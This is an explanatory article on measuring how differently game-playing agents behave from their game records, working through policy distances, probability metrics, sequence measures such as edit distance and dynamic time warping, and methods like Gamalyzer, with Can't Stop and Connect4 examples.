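# Measuring how differently game-playing agents behave from records of their games

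## Policies, trajectories and distances

A game-playing agent is anything that chooses moves in a game, such as a person, a hand-written program or a neural network. Researchers can compare two agents directly, by putting both in the same positions and noting what each would do, or indirectly, by comparing records of the games each has played. The direct comparison is cleaner, but often researchers have only the records and must estimate from them how different the agents are.

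Agents with the same win rate can still behave differently. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) covers eleven language models working on the same task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. All eleven finished the task, but some took a longer route than others. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) points out that two agents can also earn the same reward while behaving in plainly different ways.

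### States, actions, policies and trajectories

The dice game Can't Stop is simple enough to illustrate the definitions. Its board has eleven tracks, numbered 2 to 12. On a turn, the player rolls four dice, splits them into two pairs and advances a marker on the track that matches each pair's sum. The player then either stops and keeps the turn's progress, or rolls again and loses that progress if the new dice allow no move. The first player to complete three tracks wins.

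A *state* is everything about the current position that affects what can happen next. Here that means the place of every marker, the progress still at risk this turn, and whose turn it is. An *action* is one of the choices the rules allow in that state, such as stopping or rolling on. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. With three markers well advanced, a cautious player might stop with probability 0.9 and roll on with probability 0.1. An agent that always makes the same choice in the same state also has a policy, which gives that choice probability 1 and every other action probability 0.

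The next state depends on the dice as well as the agent's action, so we write g(s′ | s, a) for the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. This probability describes the game's own randomness. *PyTAG* (Balla, Long and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software framework for training agents on modern tabletop games, lists the usual sources of this randomness as dice, shuffled decks and randomised starting set-ups. Many of these games also hide part of the state, such as an opponent's hand, so a player's policy can depend only on what that player sees. To any one agent, the other players' moves are much like dice rolls, because they also change the state between its turns.

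A *trajectory*, also known as a play trace, is the record of one game: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on to the final state. Its probability is a product, and Fujikawa and colleagues write it in essentially this form:

Pr(trajectory) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × g(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × g(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The game determines every term except the π terms, which come from the agent. Can't Stop is played with dice, so two games by the same player will almost never match, and one record is weak evidence of how the player behaves. Comparisons therefore use batches of games, and any difference between two batches reflects both the agents' choices and the luck of the dice.

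A *policy distance* is the difference between two agents' action probabilities in the same states, averaged over a chosen set of states. A *trajectory distance* is any number computed from two agents' recorded games that is meant to measure how differently they play.

### Four kinds of agent

Most of the experiments on this subject use some mixture of four kinds of agent.

*Random play* picks among the legal actions with equal probability. Its policy is therefore known exactly in every state.

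*One-step look-ahead* tries each available action in a copy of the game and takes the one that leads to the highest-scoring next state, breaking ties at random. In a game without dice or hidden cards, its policy puts probability 1 on a single action unless there is a tie.

*Monte Carlo tree search* simulates many continuations from the current position and builds a tree of moves, keeping a running value and a visit count for each move. It returns more often to moves that have done well so far. When time runs out, the agent normally plays the most visited move, as *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes.

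A *learned neural policy* is a network that turns a description of the state into a probability for each action. It is often trained by self-play, in which every player is a copy of the same agent. The network has far fewer weights than the game has states, so it must generalise. It produces an answer even in states that never came up in training, but that answer may be poor; the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes it only as "hopefully appropriate".

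### What a log holds, and why the policy is missing

Logs differ in what they record. *JSON-Bag* (Nguyen, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2025), a study of six tabletop games, is the most direct test of the link between the two kinds of distance. It stored the sequence of game states without explicitly recording the actions. *Identification of Play Styles in Universal Fighting Engine* (2021) used snapshots of a fighting game at every frame and identified each action from a few fields in the snapshot. A written record of a Go game lists only the moves, but anyone who knows the rules can replay them to recover every position. In Can't Stop, this is possible only if the log also includes the dice rolls.

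Missing actions can be harder to restore than missing states. Suppose a Can't Stop log stores the board only at the end of each turn, and a marker on track 7 has moved two spaces. The player may have rolled once and made two sevens, or made one seven and risked rolling again. These are different decisions, but the log records them the same way. In a more awkward case, which Kanervisto and colleagues raise in a footnote, an action has no effect on the environment, and it is unclear whether an outside observer should say that the agent acted at all.

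In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation on measuring style, Lin (2025) distinguishes what an observer may have access to (states, actions, rewards and final results) from what is internal to the agent, such as its memory or risk preference. When a record contains only final results, agents have to be compared by outcome. Lin points out that this is unreliable, because agents that decide differently can get the same results, and agents with the same policy can get different results if they started from different positions or met different partners.

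Researchers might prefer to query the agent itself even when they have a complete log, but this is often impossible for at least three reasons.

When the agent is a person, nobody can put them in the same position a hundred times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and count how often they choose each move.

The agent may be a closed program, as in *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), where a language model watches a hidden program play one of five games and must write a program that acts the same way. The model can also write opponents that steer the hidden program into revealing positions, but it cannot place the program directly in a chosen state. The benchmark has 75 hidden programs, the longest about 500 lines of code. On states from held-out games, the best of twelve models closed 72% of the gap between a simple starter program and the hidden one, and the weakest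 closed 34%. Play traces therefore carry a good deal of information about the policy, but how much of it a model recovers varies widely. The task is easier than the general one because the benchmark treats each hidden policy as giving one fixed action per state. If a player's actions vary in the same state, its policy has to be estimated from how often it takes each action.

An agent may also be available but too slow to query repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the policies of their random and one-step agents by asking for an action 100 times in each state. Their tree-search agents took 64 or 128 milliseconds per decision, so the same procedure would have taken 6 to 13 seconds per state for each agent. They judged this too slow and converted the search's visit counts into probabilities instead. This is a sensible shortcut, but visit counts describe how the search divided its effort,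 and an agent that always plays the most-visited move has a more concentrated policy than its counts suggest.

### Measuring the difference between two distributions

A policy gives a probability distribution over actions in each state. Many summaries of a batch of games are also distributions, such as the share of time an agent spends in each state. The same formulas can therefore measure the distance between two policies or between two such summaries.

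In mathematics, a number d(P, Q) counts as a distance, or metric, if it is symmetric, so that d(P, Q) = d(Q, P), is zero exactly when P and Q are identical, and obeys the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality says that the distance from P to R is never greater than the distance from P to Q plus the distance from Q to R. Without it, agent B can be close to both A and C while A and C are far apart, and grouping agents by closeness makes little sense. Kanervisto and colleagues require only that a measure of behaviour be symmetric and never negative, which is enough for ranking pairs of agents by similarity but weaker than one would like for anything else.

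Plaat describes a standard kind of policy that takes the action it rates best 90% of the time and another action, chosen at random, the remaining 10%. Suppose two players of Can't Stop use such policies and are in the same state. If the first rates stopping best and the second rates rolling best, their probabilities for (stop, roll) are P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.1, 0.9).

**Total variation** is half the sum of the absolute differences:

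TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)| = ½ (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8

Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and is a true distance. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, a survey of ten such measures, interpret it as the share of the time two players would still differ if their random choices were linked to agree as often as their probabilities permit. Here that share is 80%.

**Kullback-Leibler divergence** averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by the first distribution. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit:

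KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log₂ (P(a) / Q(a)) = 0.9 log₂ 9 + 0.1 log₂ (1/9) ≈ 2.54 bits

One can read this as the average evidence from a single observed choice that the player is P and not Q. It suits trajectories well, because the logarithm turns a long product of probabilities into a sum. But it is not a distance, because it generally changes when the two players are swapped. Swapping P and Q makes no difference here only because they are mirror images. For an undecided player R = (0.5, 0.5), KL(P‖R) is 0.53 bits and KL(R‖P) is 0.74. The triangle inequality also fails, because KL(P‖R) and KL(R‖Q) add up to 1.27 bits, half of KL(P‖Q).

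The biggest practical problem with the divergence is that it becomes infinite whenever P gives some probability to an action that Q never takes. This happens constantly with real logs, since a rare action may turn up in one player's games and never in the other's. Kanervisto and colleagues used half the sum of absolute differences instead of the divergence for one of their comparisons, because so many entries were zero.

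**Jensen-Shannon distance** repairs these faults by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q). The average is zero only where both distributions are, so nothing becomes infinite. In the example M = (0.5, 0.5), and each player's divergence from M is 0.53 bits. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of those two numbers, again 0.53, and the distance is its square root:

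JS(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)) ≈ 0.73

The square root makes the distance satisfy the triangle inequality. Without it, the distances from P to R and from R to Q add up to 0.29, less than the direct distance of 0.53 from P to Q. With it, the total is 0.77 and the direct distance is 0.73. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Nguyen and colleagues reverse this in one sentence, giving 1 for identical distributions, but their formulas are the standard ones and give 0.

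Total variation, Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon do not account for how similar two different actions are. Rahmani and colleagues give an example from poker. If the hidden program would bet 100 chips, a program that bets 90 is much closer than one that folds, but both are wrong if only exact matches count.

**Wasserstein distance** handles such cases. It is the smallest average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it requires first deciding how far apart any two actions are. If every pair of different actions is one unit apart, it equals total variation, as *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes in its appendix. The table below shows the stop-or-roll example and two poker comparisons, with a fold counted as a bet of zero.

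| Measure | (0.9, 0.1) against (0.1, 0.9) | Always bet 100 against always bet 90 | Always bet 100 against always fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 2.54 bits | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.8 | 10 chips | 100 chips |

Only the last row distinguishes the two poker cases. This distinction depends on the decision to treat a fold as a bet of zero. A poker player might well dispute that decision, and a different one would give a different number.

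### What people use these measures for

One common use of these distances is to find varied strategies. A designer who wants a set of agents that test a game in different ways can measure a new candidate's distance from the existing agents to judge whether it adds anything. Some training methods also use a distance during learning. Kanervisto and colleagues describe methods that reward an agent for behaving unlike earlier ones, methods that pull it towards an expert's behaviour, and methods that limit how much its behaviour can change in a single update.

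Game studios and researchers also group players by style, usually from logs because the players are people. Nguyen and colleagues offer their measure partly as a way to do this without hand-picking the features that seem to matter in each game.

Recognising a player is a stricter task. The fighting-game study examined whether human-controlled and computer-controlled characters have identifiable styles, and whether a style persists when the opponent changes. Lin tested identification among 200 Go players and lists verifying behaviour as one possible application outside games.

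The last use is checking whether a new version of an agent plays differently from the old one. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a similar problem in simulated robot control, where policies trained separately on the same task may all do well but move differently. The study ran the policies for 20 trajectories of 100 steps, measured how far apart their actions were at every step, and found that a constraint added during training brought them closer together. In a running task, the policies trained with the constraint all started with the same wide jump, while those trained without it looked distinct. That comparison used the policies themselves. Before concluding anything, someone who has only the logs of two versions also needs to know how far apart two batches of games by the *same* version would be.

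## What it means for two policies to differ

Comparing the weights of two neural networks is not a reliable way to measure how differently they behave, because different weights can produce the same policy. For example, suppose a network has a single hidden unit that multiplies its input by 2, replaces any negative result with zero and multiplies what remains by 3. If the two multipliers were 6 and 1 instead, the network would give the same output for every input. A tiny change in the weights can also change which action an agent chooses when the decision is close. *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2022) ranks descriptions of a policy by how much detail they keep. In that ranking, network weights keep the most detail and have no relevance to the task. People and hand-written programs also have no network weights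 to compare.

A policy distance therefore has to compare what the agents would do. Most published versions are special cases of one formula:

D(A, B) = Σ w(s) × d(π_A(· | s), π_B(· | s))

Here d is the distance between the two agents' action probabilities in state s, and w(s) is the weight of state s in the average, with the weights summing to 1. Anyone who uses the formula has to choose w and d, and for many agents also has to estimate the probabilities π. Each of these steps can change which agents come out as similar, so two agents do not have a single policy distance.

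### Which states to average over

Suppose that in a simplified turn of Can't Stop no roll ever fails. The player decides whether to roll on after the first, second and third rolls, and the turn ends after the fourth at the latest. That gives three states. Three players roll on with these probabilities:

| Player | After the first roll | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
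| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

A and B both stop after the second roll, so neither reaches the third and their turns look identical. If we use total variation as the per-state distance, the distance in each state is the difference between two numbers in a column.

A random player rolls again half the time, so it reaches the first state in every turn, the second in half of its turns and the third in a quarter. The states therefore get weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 in the average. The table shows the distances for this weighting and three others.

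| States averaged over | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Random play | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| The two players' own turns | 0 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| All three players' turns, pooled | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

A's nearest neighbour is C in the first two rows and B in the last two. None of these results is wrong. B's untested habit of rolling on matters if B might have to take over someone else's turn after the third roll, but not if the question is how differently A and B play their own games.

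Averaging over each pair's own turns, which seems the natural choice, breaks the triangle inequality because each pair has its own set of states. The distance is 0 between A and B and 0.18 between A and C, but 0.27 between B and C. Using a single pool of states for all players restores the inequality, but adding C to the comparison then raises the distance between A and B from 0 to 0.06. Using only one player's turns makes the distance asymmetric. A and C are 0.20 apart on A's turns and 0.17 apart on C's.

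Researchers have used all of these options. In a small grid world, Kanervisto and colleagues summed the differences over every cell that was not a wall, with equal weight for each. Covering every state is impossible in a game with billions of them, and probably undesirable, since most never come up and a network's outputs there may be arbitrary. Equal weighting can also hide differences in the few decisions that matter. In a grid world called Doorway, Zhang and colleagues found that an unweighted average of action differences failed to show how differently two policies turned out. They suggest concentrating on key states, but action probabilities alone are not enough to identify them.

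Nguyen and colleagues took states from random play to save computation, but acknowledged that states from the agents' own play might better show how the agents differ. Rahmani and colleagues used only the hidden program's own games. Otherwise, an imitator could score well by steering into states where the right action is easy to guess.

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) trained groups of agents on four multiplayer games. They simulated games within each group and pooled states drawn at random from all the agents' play. They then estimated every agent's action probabilities in every pooled state and averaged the total variation between policies over all pairs of agents in a group. In an apple-gathering game, the average was 0.20 for groups of two and 0.49 for groups of eight. In a traffic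 game, it rose only from 0.08 to 0.18.

McKee and colleagues describe this number as the probability that two agents from the group choose different actions in the same state. That is right when each agent always makes the same choice in a given state. But two agents that each toss a fair coin to choose between the same two actions have a total variation of 0 and still choose differently half the time.

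### How to compare two choices in one state

Hu, Pu and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* how the Wasserstein distance can mislead. Three agents face five numbered actions. The first always takes action 1, the second action 4 and the third action 5. If the calculation treats the action numbers as positions on a line, the first two agents are 3 apart and the last two are 1 apart. But the numbers are only labels, and renumbering the actions would change these distances. If actions 4 and 5 are "fire" and "retreat", they are no more alike than actions 1 and 4. The Hellinger distance, which like total variation depends only on how much the probabilities overlap, is 1 for both pairs.

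The fault comes from how the actions are spaced, not from the Wasserstein distance itself. For poker bets, which have real magnitudes, Rahmani and colleagues use a logarithmic scale that depends on the player's stack. With 1,000 chips, bets of 90 and 100 are about 0.015 apart, while folding is at distance 1 from every other action. For a game in which a snake moves up, down, left or right, they count any mismatch as 1. They considered counting a neighbouring direction as half a mismatch but rejected this because the same direction can be the best move on one board and fatal on another.

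Even a sensible per-state distance compares choices but not where they lead. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, give an example with several routes across a five-by-five grid. Two of them run along the diagonal and look alike, and another follows the edge. Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite between the first diagonal route and either the second diagonal route or the edge route. A Wasserstein distance on actions wrongly puts the two diagonal routes further apart (1/2) than a diagonal route and the edge route (1/8).

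One remedy is to compare the probabilities of the *next state* instead of the probabilities of the actions. Two actions with the same effect, or with no effect, then count as the same choice. Zhang and colleagues tried three options and found this the best general one, though none was best for every purpose. However, the researcher must know or estimate what each action would have done.

### Agents that do not state their probabilities

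A neural policy usually outputs its action probabilities, but many other agents return only a move, so their probabilities have to be estimated by repeated sampling. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 moves from their simpler agents in the same state, which gives a standard error of 0.05 when the true probability is 0.5.

When two agents behave alike, sampling error inflates the measured distance between them, because a distance cannot be negative. Two identical agents that choose evenly between two actions will appear about 0.06 apart in total variation, on average, after 100 requests each. With twenty actions, the figure is about 0.24. Averaging over more states does not remove this error, because it has the same sign in every state. More requests per state do reduce it, but halving it takes about four times as many. The error is smaller for agents that differ a lot, and it is zero for agents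 that never vary their choice. A comparison of several agents can therefore be least reliable for the most similar pairs.

Rare actions cause a separate problem because a sample can miss them. An action with probability 0.01 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 requests. Missing it barely affects total variation, but it can make an estimated Kullback-Leibler divergence infinite when the true value is finite. *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (2021), which derives error bounds for divergences computed from samples, handles the probability of missed outcomes separately.

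Visit counts, the quicker substitute for tree-search agents, have errors of their own. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill and colleagues, 2020) shows that in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, each move's share of visits approximates its probability under a particular policy. That policy maximizes expected value minus a penalty for departing from what the program's network suggested before the search. If the policy stays fixed while the search runs, each move's share differs from its probability by at most (k − 1)/(k + N), where k is the number of moves and N the number of simulations. (The shares include one extra visit per move, to avoid division by zero.) With ten moves, the bound is 0.15 after 50 simulations and below 0.02 after 500.

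Reading visit counts as a policy is therefore riskiest when the search is short. The visit shares are then coarse fractions, some moves may have no visits, and a strong move found late will have too few. Grill and colleagues raise these points to explain weak play, but they are also sources of measurement error when the counts are read as a policy. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes how to compute the exact solution efficiently, and one could use that instead of the counts. But an agent that chooses its moves by visit count does not follow the exact solution, so this would measure a somewhat different agent.

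The conversion from counts to probabilities also matters. Nguyen and colleagues applied a softmax, which exponentiates each number and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two moves have 60 and 40 visits, a softmax gives the first move a probability of almost exactly 1 when applied to the raw counts, but 0.55 when applied to the shares, 0.6 and 0.4. These figures may both be wrong. If the agent always plays its most visited move, its true policy is the fraction of repeated searches in which each move gets the most visits, which can't be measured from a single search.

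### System Neural Diversity

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, avoid sampling actions altogether. Their agents are simulated robots whose networks output a normal distribution over actions such as velocities. The method has five steps:

1. Run the team several times and collect every observation that every robot receives.
2. Feed each observation to the networks of robots i and j, whichever robot originally received it.
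3. Compute the Wasserstein distance between the two resulting distributions. For a single action dimension with means μ and standard deviations σ, it is √((μᵢ − μⱼ)² + (σᵢ − σⱼ)²).
4. Average over all the observations to get the distance between i and j.
5. Average over all pairs of robots to get one number for the team.

The Wasserstein distance suits this setting because there is a natural way to measure how far apart two velocities are. As two robots' actions become less random, the Wasserstein distance approaches the gap between their most likely velocities, whereas the Kullback-Leibler divergence goes to infinity.

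Bettini and colleagues define the distance as an integral that counts every possible observation equally, but they compute it on observations from actual runs. They say this sampling has no bias, which is true for estimating an average over the observations the team encounters, but not for estimating the integral. The average is more useful because, as they note, a network's behaviour may be undefined on observations that did not occur in training.

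The method assumes that all the robots have the same kinds of observations and actions, that the actions follow normal distributions, and that the researcher can run the networks. The result is in units of action, so a value of 1.5 in one task is hard to compare with a value of 1.5 in another.

In a test in which robots navigated to assigned goals, robots with the same goal learned nearly the same policy, and the distance between their policies fell close to zero. With two goals split evenly, the team number was 1.49 for two robots, 0.98 for four and 0.81 for eight. It fell because a larger share of the pairs in bigger teams have the same goal, which lowers the average, and not because the two kinds of behaviour had moved closer together. For the difference between two agents, the relevant result is therefore the one from step 4, not step 5.

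### Multi-Agent Policy Distance and its successor

Hu and colleagues designed Multi-Agent Policy Distance to also handle discrete actions, distributions that are not normal, and agents with different sets of actions. An encoder network takes an observation and an agent's action probabilities and outputs a normal distribution over a few abstract variables, which gives all agents a common representation. A decoder network reconstructs the action probabilities from the observation and a sample from that distribution. The two networks are trained to make the reconstruction accurate and to keep the encoder's distributions close to a standard one. The policy distance is the Wasserstein distance between two agents' encoded distributions, accumulated over observations from actual runs.

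The test used fifteen agents in three colours, each of which had to move to the landmark of its own colour. In the results shown, which used only 100 steps of data, agents of the same colour were less than 1.1 apart and agents of different colours were more than 2.1 apart.

The same agents can be clearly different or almost identical, depending on which feature of their behaviour is compared. Hu and colleagues also trained a version whose decoder predicts a chosen feature of behaviour instead of the action. When the feature was how close an agent came to landmark 1, agents of different colours were about three times as far apart as agents of the same colour. When the feature was how close an agent came to its *own* landmark, every distance fell below 0.01.

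The learned code removes the problem of arbitrary action numbers, but the scale of its distances is a by-product of training. Training the encoder to preserve enough information to rebuild the action probabilities does not ensure that equally large differences in behaviour end up equally far apart, so distances from two separately trained encoders are not obviously comparable. Hu and colleagues also state that a distance of zero under their measure implies equal network weights, but the one-unit networks at the start of this section are a counterexample.

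*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026, first released in December 2025) extends the approach. It defines separate distances for differences in what agents observe, how the environment affects them, how they affect it, what they are rewarded for, and their policies. Each distance is an average over inputs x with explicit weights p(x), which the two earlier methods had left out of their formulas. In practice the weights come from a pool of games played during training. This avoids many marginal states that random play would visit, but the pool can include states that only earlier, weaker versions of the agents reached.

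The paper proves that the average is a true distance whenever the per-input distance is a true distance. The proof that a distance of zero means the policies are identical requires every input to have some weight, which a pool of actual games does not guarantee. In the Can't Stop example, players A and B have different policies, but the distance between them is zero when measured on their own turns.

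Another variant needs only recorded inputs and outputs, not access to the agents' policies. It learns to predict each agent's output from the input and the agent's identity number. Because the identity number is an input, the encoder can give two identical agents different codes. The distance between them is then small but not zero, so a user has to decide how small it must be to call two agents the same.

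## Comparing games as sequences and as counts

Researchers can treat a recorded game as a sequence, which keeps the order of events, or as a bag, which keeps only how often each event occurred. In both cases they first have to decide what counts as an event.

Connect4 is a convenient example. Two players take turns dropping discs into the columns of an upright grid, and the first to line up four discs wins. Suppose that on a grid with eight columns, one player wins three games in five moves each, against an opponent who never blocks:

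| Game | Columns played |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 8, 6 |
| 3 | 8, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Games 1 and 2 contain the same moves in a different order. In game 3, the player builds the row of four one column further left.

### Edit distance

The simplest comparison, the Hamming distance, counts the positions where two games differ. Games 1 and 2 differ in their first four positions, so their distance is 4. That seems too large, because the only difference is that the player dropped a disc in column 8 later in one game than in the other.

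*Edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Deleting the 8 at the start of game 1 leaves 3, 4, 5, 6, and inserting an 8 before the 6 gives game 2. The distance is 2, because a single edit that keeps the length the same changes only one position, and these games differ in four.

Longer games need a systematic method. Let D(i, j) be the fewest edits that turn the first i moves of one game into the first j moves of the other. The last step is either a deletion, an insertion or a pairing of the two latest moves, so D(i, j) is the smallest of these three numbers:

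- D(i − 1, j) + 1, for deleting move i
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, for inserting move j
- D(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the two moves differ

For games 1 (down the side) and 2 (along the top), this gives:

| | start | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **8** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **3** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **4** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **5** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
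| **6** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom-right entry is the edit distance, 2. Dividing it by the number of moves gives 0.4, which is easier to compare across games of different lengths.

The time needed to compute an edit distance grows with the product of the two strings' lengths, so long records are slow to compare. Jackson and Daley (2019), in *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights*, cut the action strings of game-playing agents into segments of fixed length and added up the edit distances between corresponding segments. This is faster, but it can count one delay several times. They give x12345 and 12345x as an example of similar strings, and these are two edits apart. If we cut both strings in half, the corresponding halves are each two edits apart, so the total rises to four.

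Sequence distances can also mislead when records differ in length. *COGENT* (2026), which compares simulated computer users with real ones, uses a sequence distance that stops at the end of the shorter record. An agent that gives up after three correct steps could then look identical to a person who took the same three steps and went on to finish. The paper therefore requires reading the distance together with the length and outcome of each run.

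### Dynamic time warping

Edit distance charges for every extra move and treats all mismatches alike. *Dynamic time warping* does neither. It pairs each item in one sequence with one or more items in the other, always moving forwards, and adds up the distances between the paired items. The result is the smallest total that any such pairing can achieve. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, write it as:

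DTW(X, Y) = min Σ d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here the sum runs over the pairs in one alignment and the minimum is over all alignments.

Suppose a marker in Can't Stop stands on spaces 1, 2 and 4 after successive turns in one game, and on spaces 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 in another. The edit distance between the two records is 2, but the time warping distance is 0 because each repeated position can pair with the same position in the shorter record. Ignoring the repeats is helpful if they appear only because positions were recorded more often in the second game. But if they are turns in which the player rolled too often and lost that turn's progress, the time warping distance leaves out a real difference in play.

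Time warping is also not a true distance, because it can be zero for sequences that are not identical and it violates the triangle inequality. For example, the sequences (1) and (1, 2) are 1 apart, and so are (1, 2) and (2, 2, 2), but (1) and (2, 2, 2) are 3 apart. Zhang and Lu divide the time-warping total by the length of the shorter sequence and subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity. Since one item can pair with many, this similarity can fall below zero when the lengths are very different.

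Time warping pairs every move in each game with at least one move in the other. If we measure the distance between two Connect4 moves in columns, the opening move of game 1 (column 8) must be paired with the opening move of game 2 (column 3), which adds 5 to the total distance. That total is 7 for games 1 and 2, compared with 2 for games 1 and 3.

*Moving Out* (2025), a study of people and AI agents moving objects together, used time warping to measure how much recorded paths varied. The average distance between two paths was larger in games by 36 human players than in games by four experts or a trained agent. Part of this difference would be expected because the first set included more people.

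A related measure, the Fréchet distance, treats a player's path as a curve. Campbell, Tremblay and Verbrugge (2015), in *Clustering Player Paths*, explain it with a man walking along one curve and his dog along the other. Both walk forwards at any speed they like, and the distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets them finish. It therefore depends on the largest gap between the curves, whereas time warping adds up all the gaps. The Hausdorff distance ignores order. It is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other.

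Campbell and colleagues used these distances to group computer-generated paths. In a level with four separate routes, the Hausdorff distance gave the least reliable groups. In a level where the groups differed by when the player slipped past a guard, it did about as well on average as the Fréchet distance, probably because each point in that test included its time, so the order could be recovered even from an unordered set of points.

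### Gamalyzer

Gamalyzer, which Joseph Osborn and Michael Mateas published in 2014, adapts edit distance to the records of any game. It keeps insertions and deletions but measures how much two events differ, instead of only whether they match. In the early version that Osborn (2013) documents, each event has a time, a player, a type and a value. Within values, two different words have a distance of 1, and the distance between two numbers is their difference divided by the range seen in the data. Entries in a list can be weighted equally, or earlier entries can count more.

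In the three Connect4 games, the columns run from 2 to 8, a range of 6. In this example, insertions and deletions each add 1 to the distance. Games 1 and 3 share their first move and are one column apart on the other four, so their distance is 4/6, or 0.67. For games 1 and 2, pairing the moves in order gives 10/6, or 1.67, slightly less than the total of 2 for the two edits. Plain edit distance puts both pairs 2 apart.

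Gamalyzer also uses a *warp window* to limit how far apart in time two matched events may be. This prevents an opening move from matching a similar move near the end, which probably served a different purpose. Suppose we record the Connect4 columns as names instead of numbers, so that matches are no longer graded. With a window of zero, games 1 and 2 are 4 apart, the same as in the position-by-position count. A window of one move reduces the distance to 2. The window also saves time, because the program fills in only a band along the diagonal of the table.

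Osborn, Samuel and colleagues (2014) write in *Evaluating Play Trace (Dis)similarity Metrics* that the method assumes players are pursuing goals, a large difference in length means a real difference in play, events arrive at roughly the same rate in every record, and events far apart in time are not comparable. A real-time game in which some players press buttons much faster than others would violate the assumption about rates.

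The result also depends on how the events are encoded. Osborn and colleagues tried two encodings of *Prom Week*, a game about the social lives of high-school students. In each move, the player chooses a character, a social action and a target, so that, for example, Chloe flirts with Doug. One encoding gave every event the type "move" and put Chloe, flirting and Doug in the value, with less weight on Doug. The other used the purpose of the action, raising romantic interest, as the type and gave equal weight to the rest.

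In this version of Gamalyzer, events of different types can never match. The encoding by purpose therefore treats flirting and making peace as different types of event, while the "move" encoding treats them as versions of the same event. Gamalyzer matched a designer's ratings more closely than simple event counts did when it used the encoding by purpose, but less closely when it used the "move" encoding.

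### Counting runs of moves

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive items. Osborn and colleagues counted how often each n-gram occurred in each of two records, added up the absolute differences between the counts, and divided the sum by the total number of n-grams in both records.

With single moves (n = 1), the distance between games 1 and 2 is 0 because they contain the same five columns. The distance between games 1 and 3 is 0.2. With pairs of moves (n = 2), game 1 shares the pairs 3-4 and 4-5 with each of the other games, so both distances are 0.5.

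Longer runs preserve more of the order, but exact repeats become rare. Eight columns allow 64 pairs and 512 triples, most of which will not occur in a small batch of games.

| Measure | Games 1 and 2 | Games 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Position-by-position mismatches | 4 | 4 |
| Edit distance | 2 | 2 |
| Graded edit distance | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Dynamic time warping, in columns | 7 | 2 |
| Single-move counts | 0 | 0.2 |
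| Two-move counts | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Game 1 is closer to game 3 under graded edit distance and time warping, but closer to game 2 under single-move counts. The other measures place it equally far from both. The choice of measure depends on whether one cares about which columns a player uses or when the player uses them.

Fujikawa and colleagues compared their language-model agents on four measures: how often the agents used each type of action, the edit distance between their action sequences, how many two-action runs they shared, and whether their first actions differed.

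### When sequence measures agree

Zhang and Lu tested four measures on eight optimisation algorithms. Each algorithm searched for the minimum of the same two-variable function, and its record was the list of points it tried. Zhang and Lu ranked the pairs of algorithms by similarity under each measure and compared the rankings.

Mean pairwise distance (which compares the two runs step by step), dynamic time warping, and an edit distance for real-valued data ranked the pairs in much the same way. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the path segments rather than their positions, gave a noticeably different ranking. For example, it put the conjugate gradient method closer to a variant of Newton's method, while the other three measures put it closer to a variant of the Nelder-Mead method.

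Zhang and Lu conclude that the three measures that agree are interchangeable. This is plausible for algorithms that start at the same point and move through a continuous space, where the steps being compared may already be nearly aligned. The agreement is weaker evidence that the measures are interchangeable for board games, where one extra move can put every later move out of step, as in games 1 and 2.

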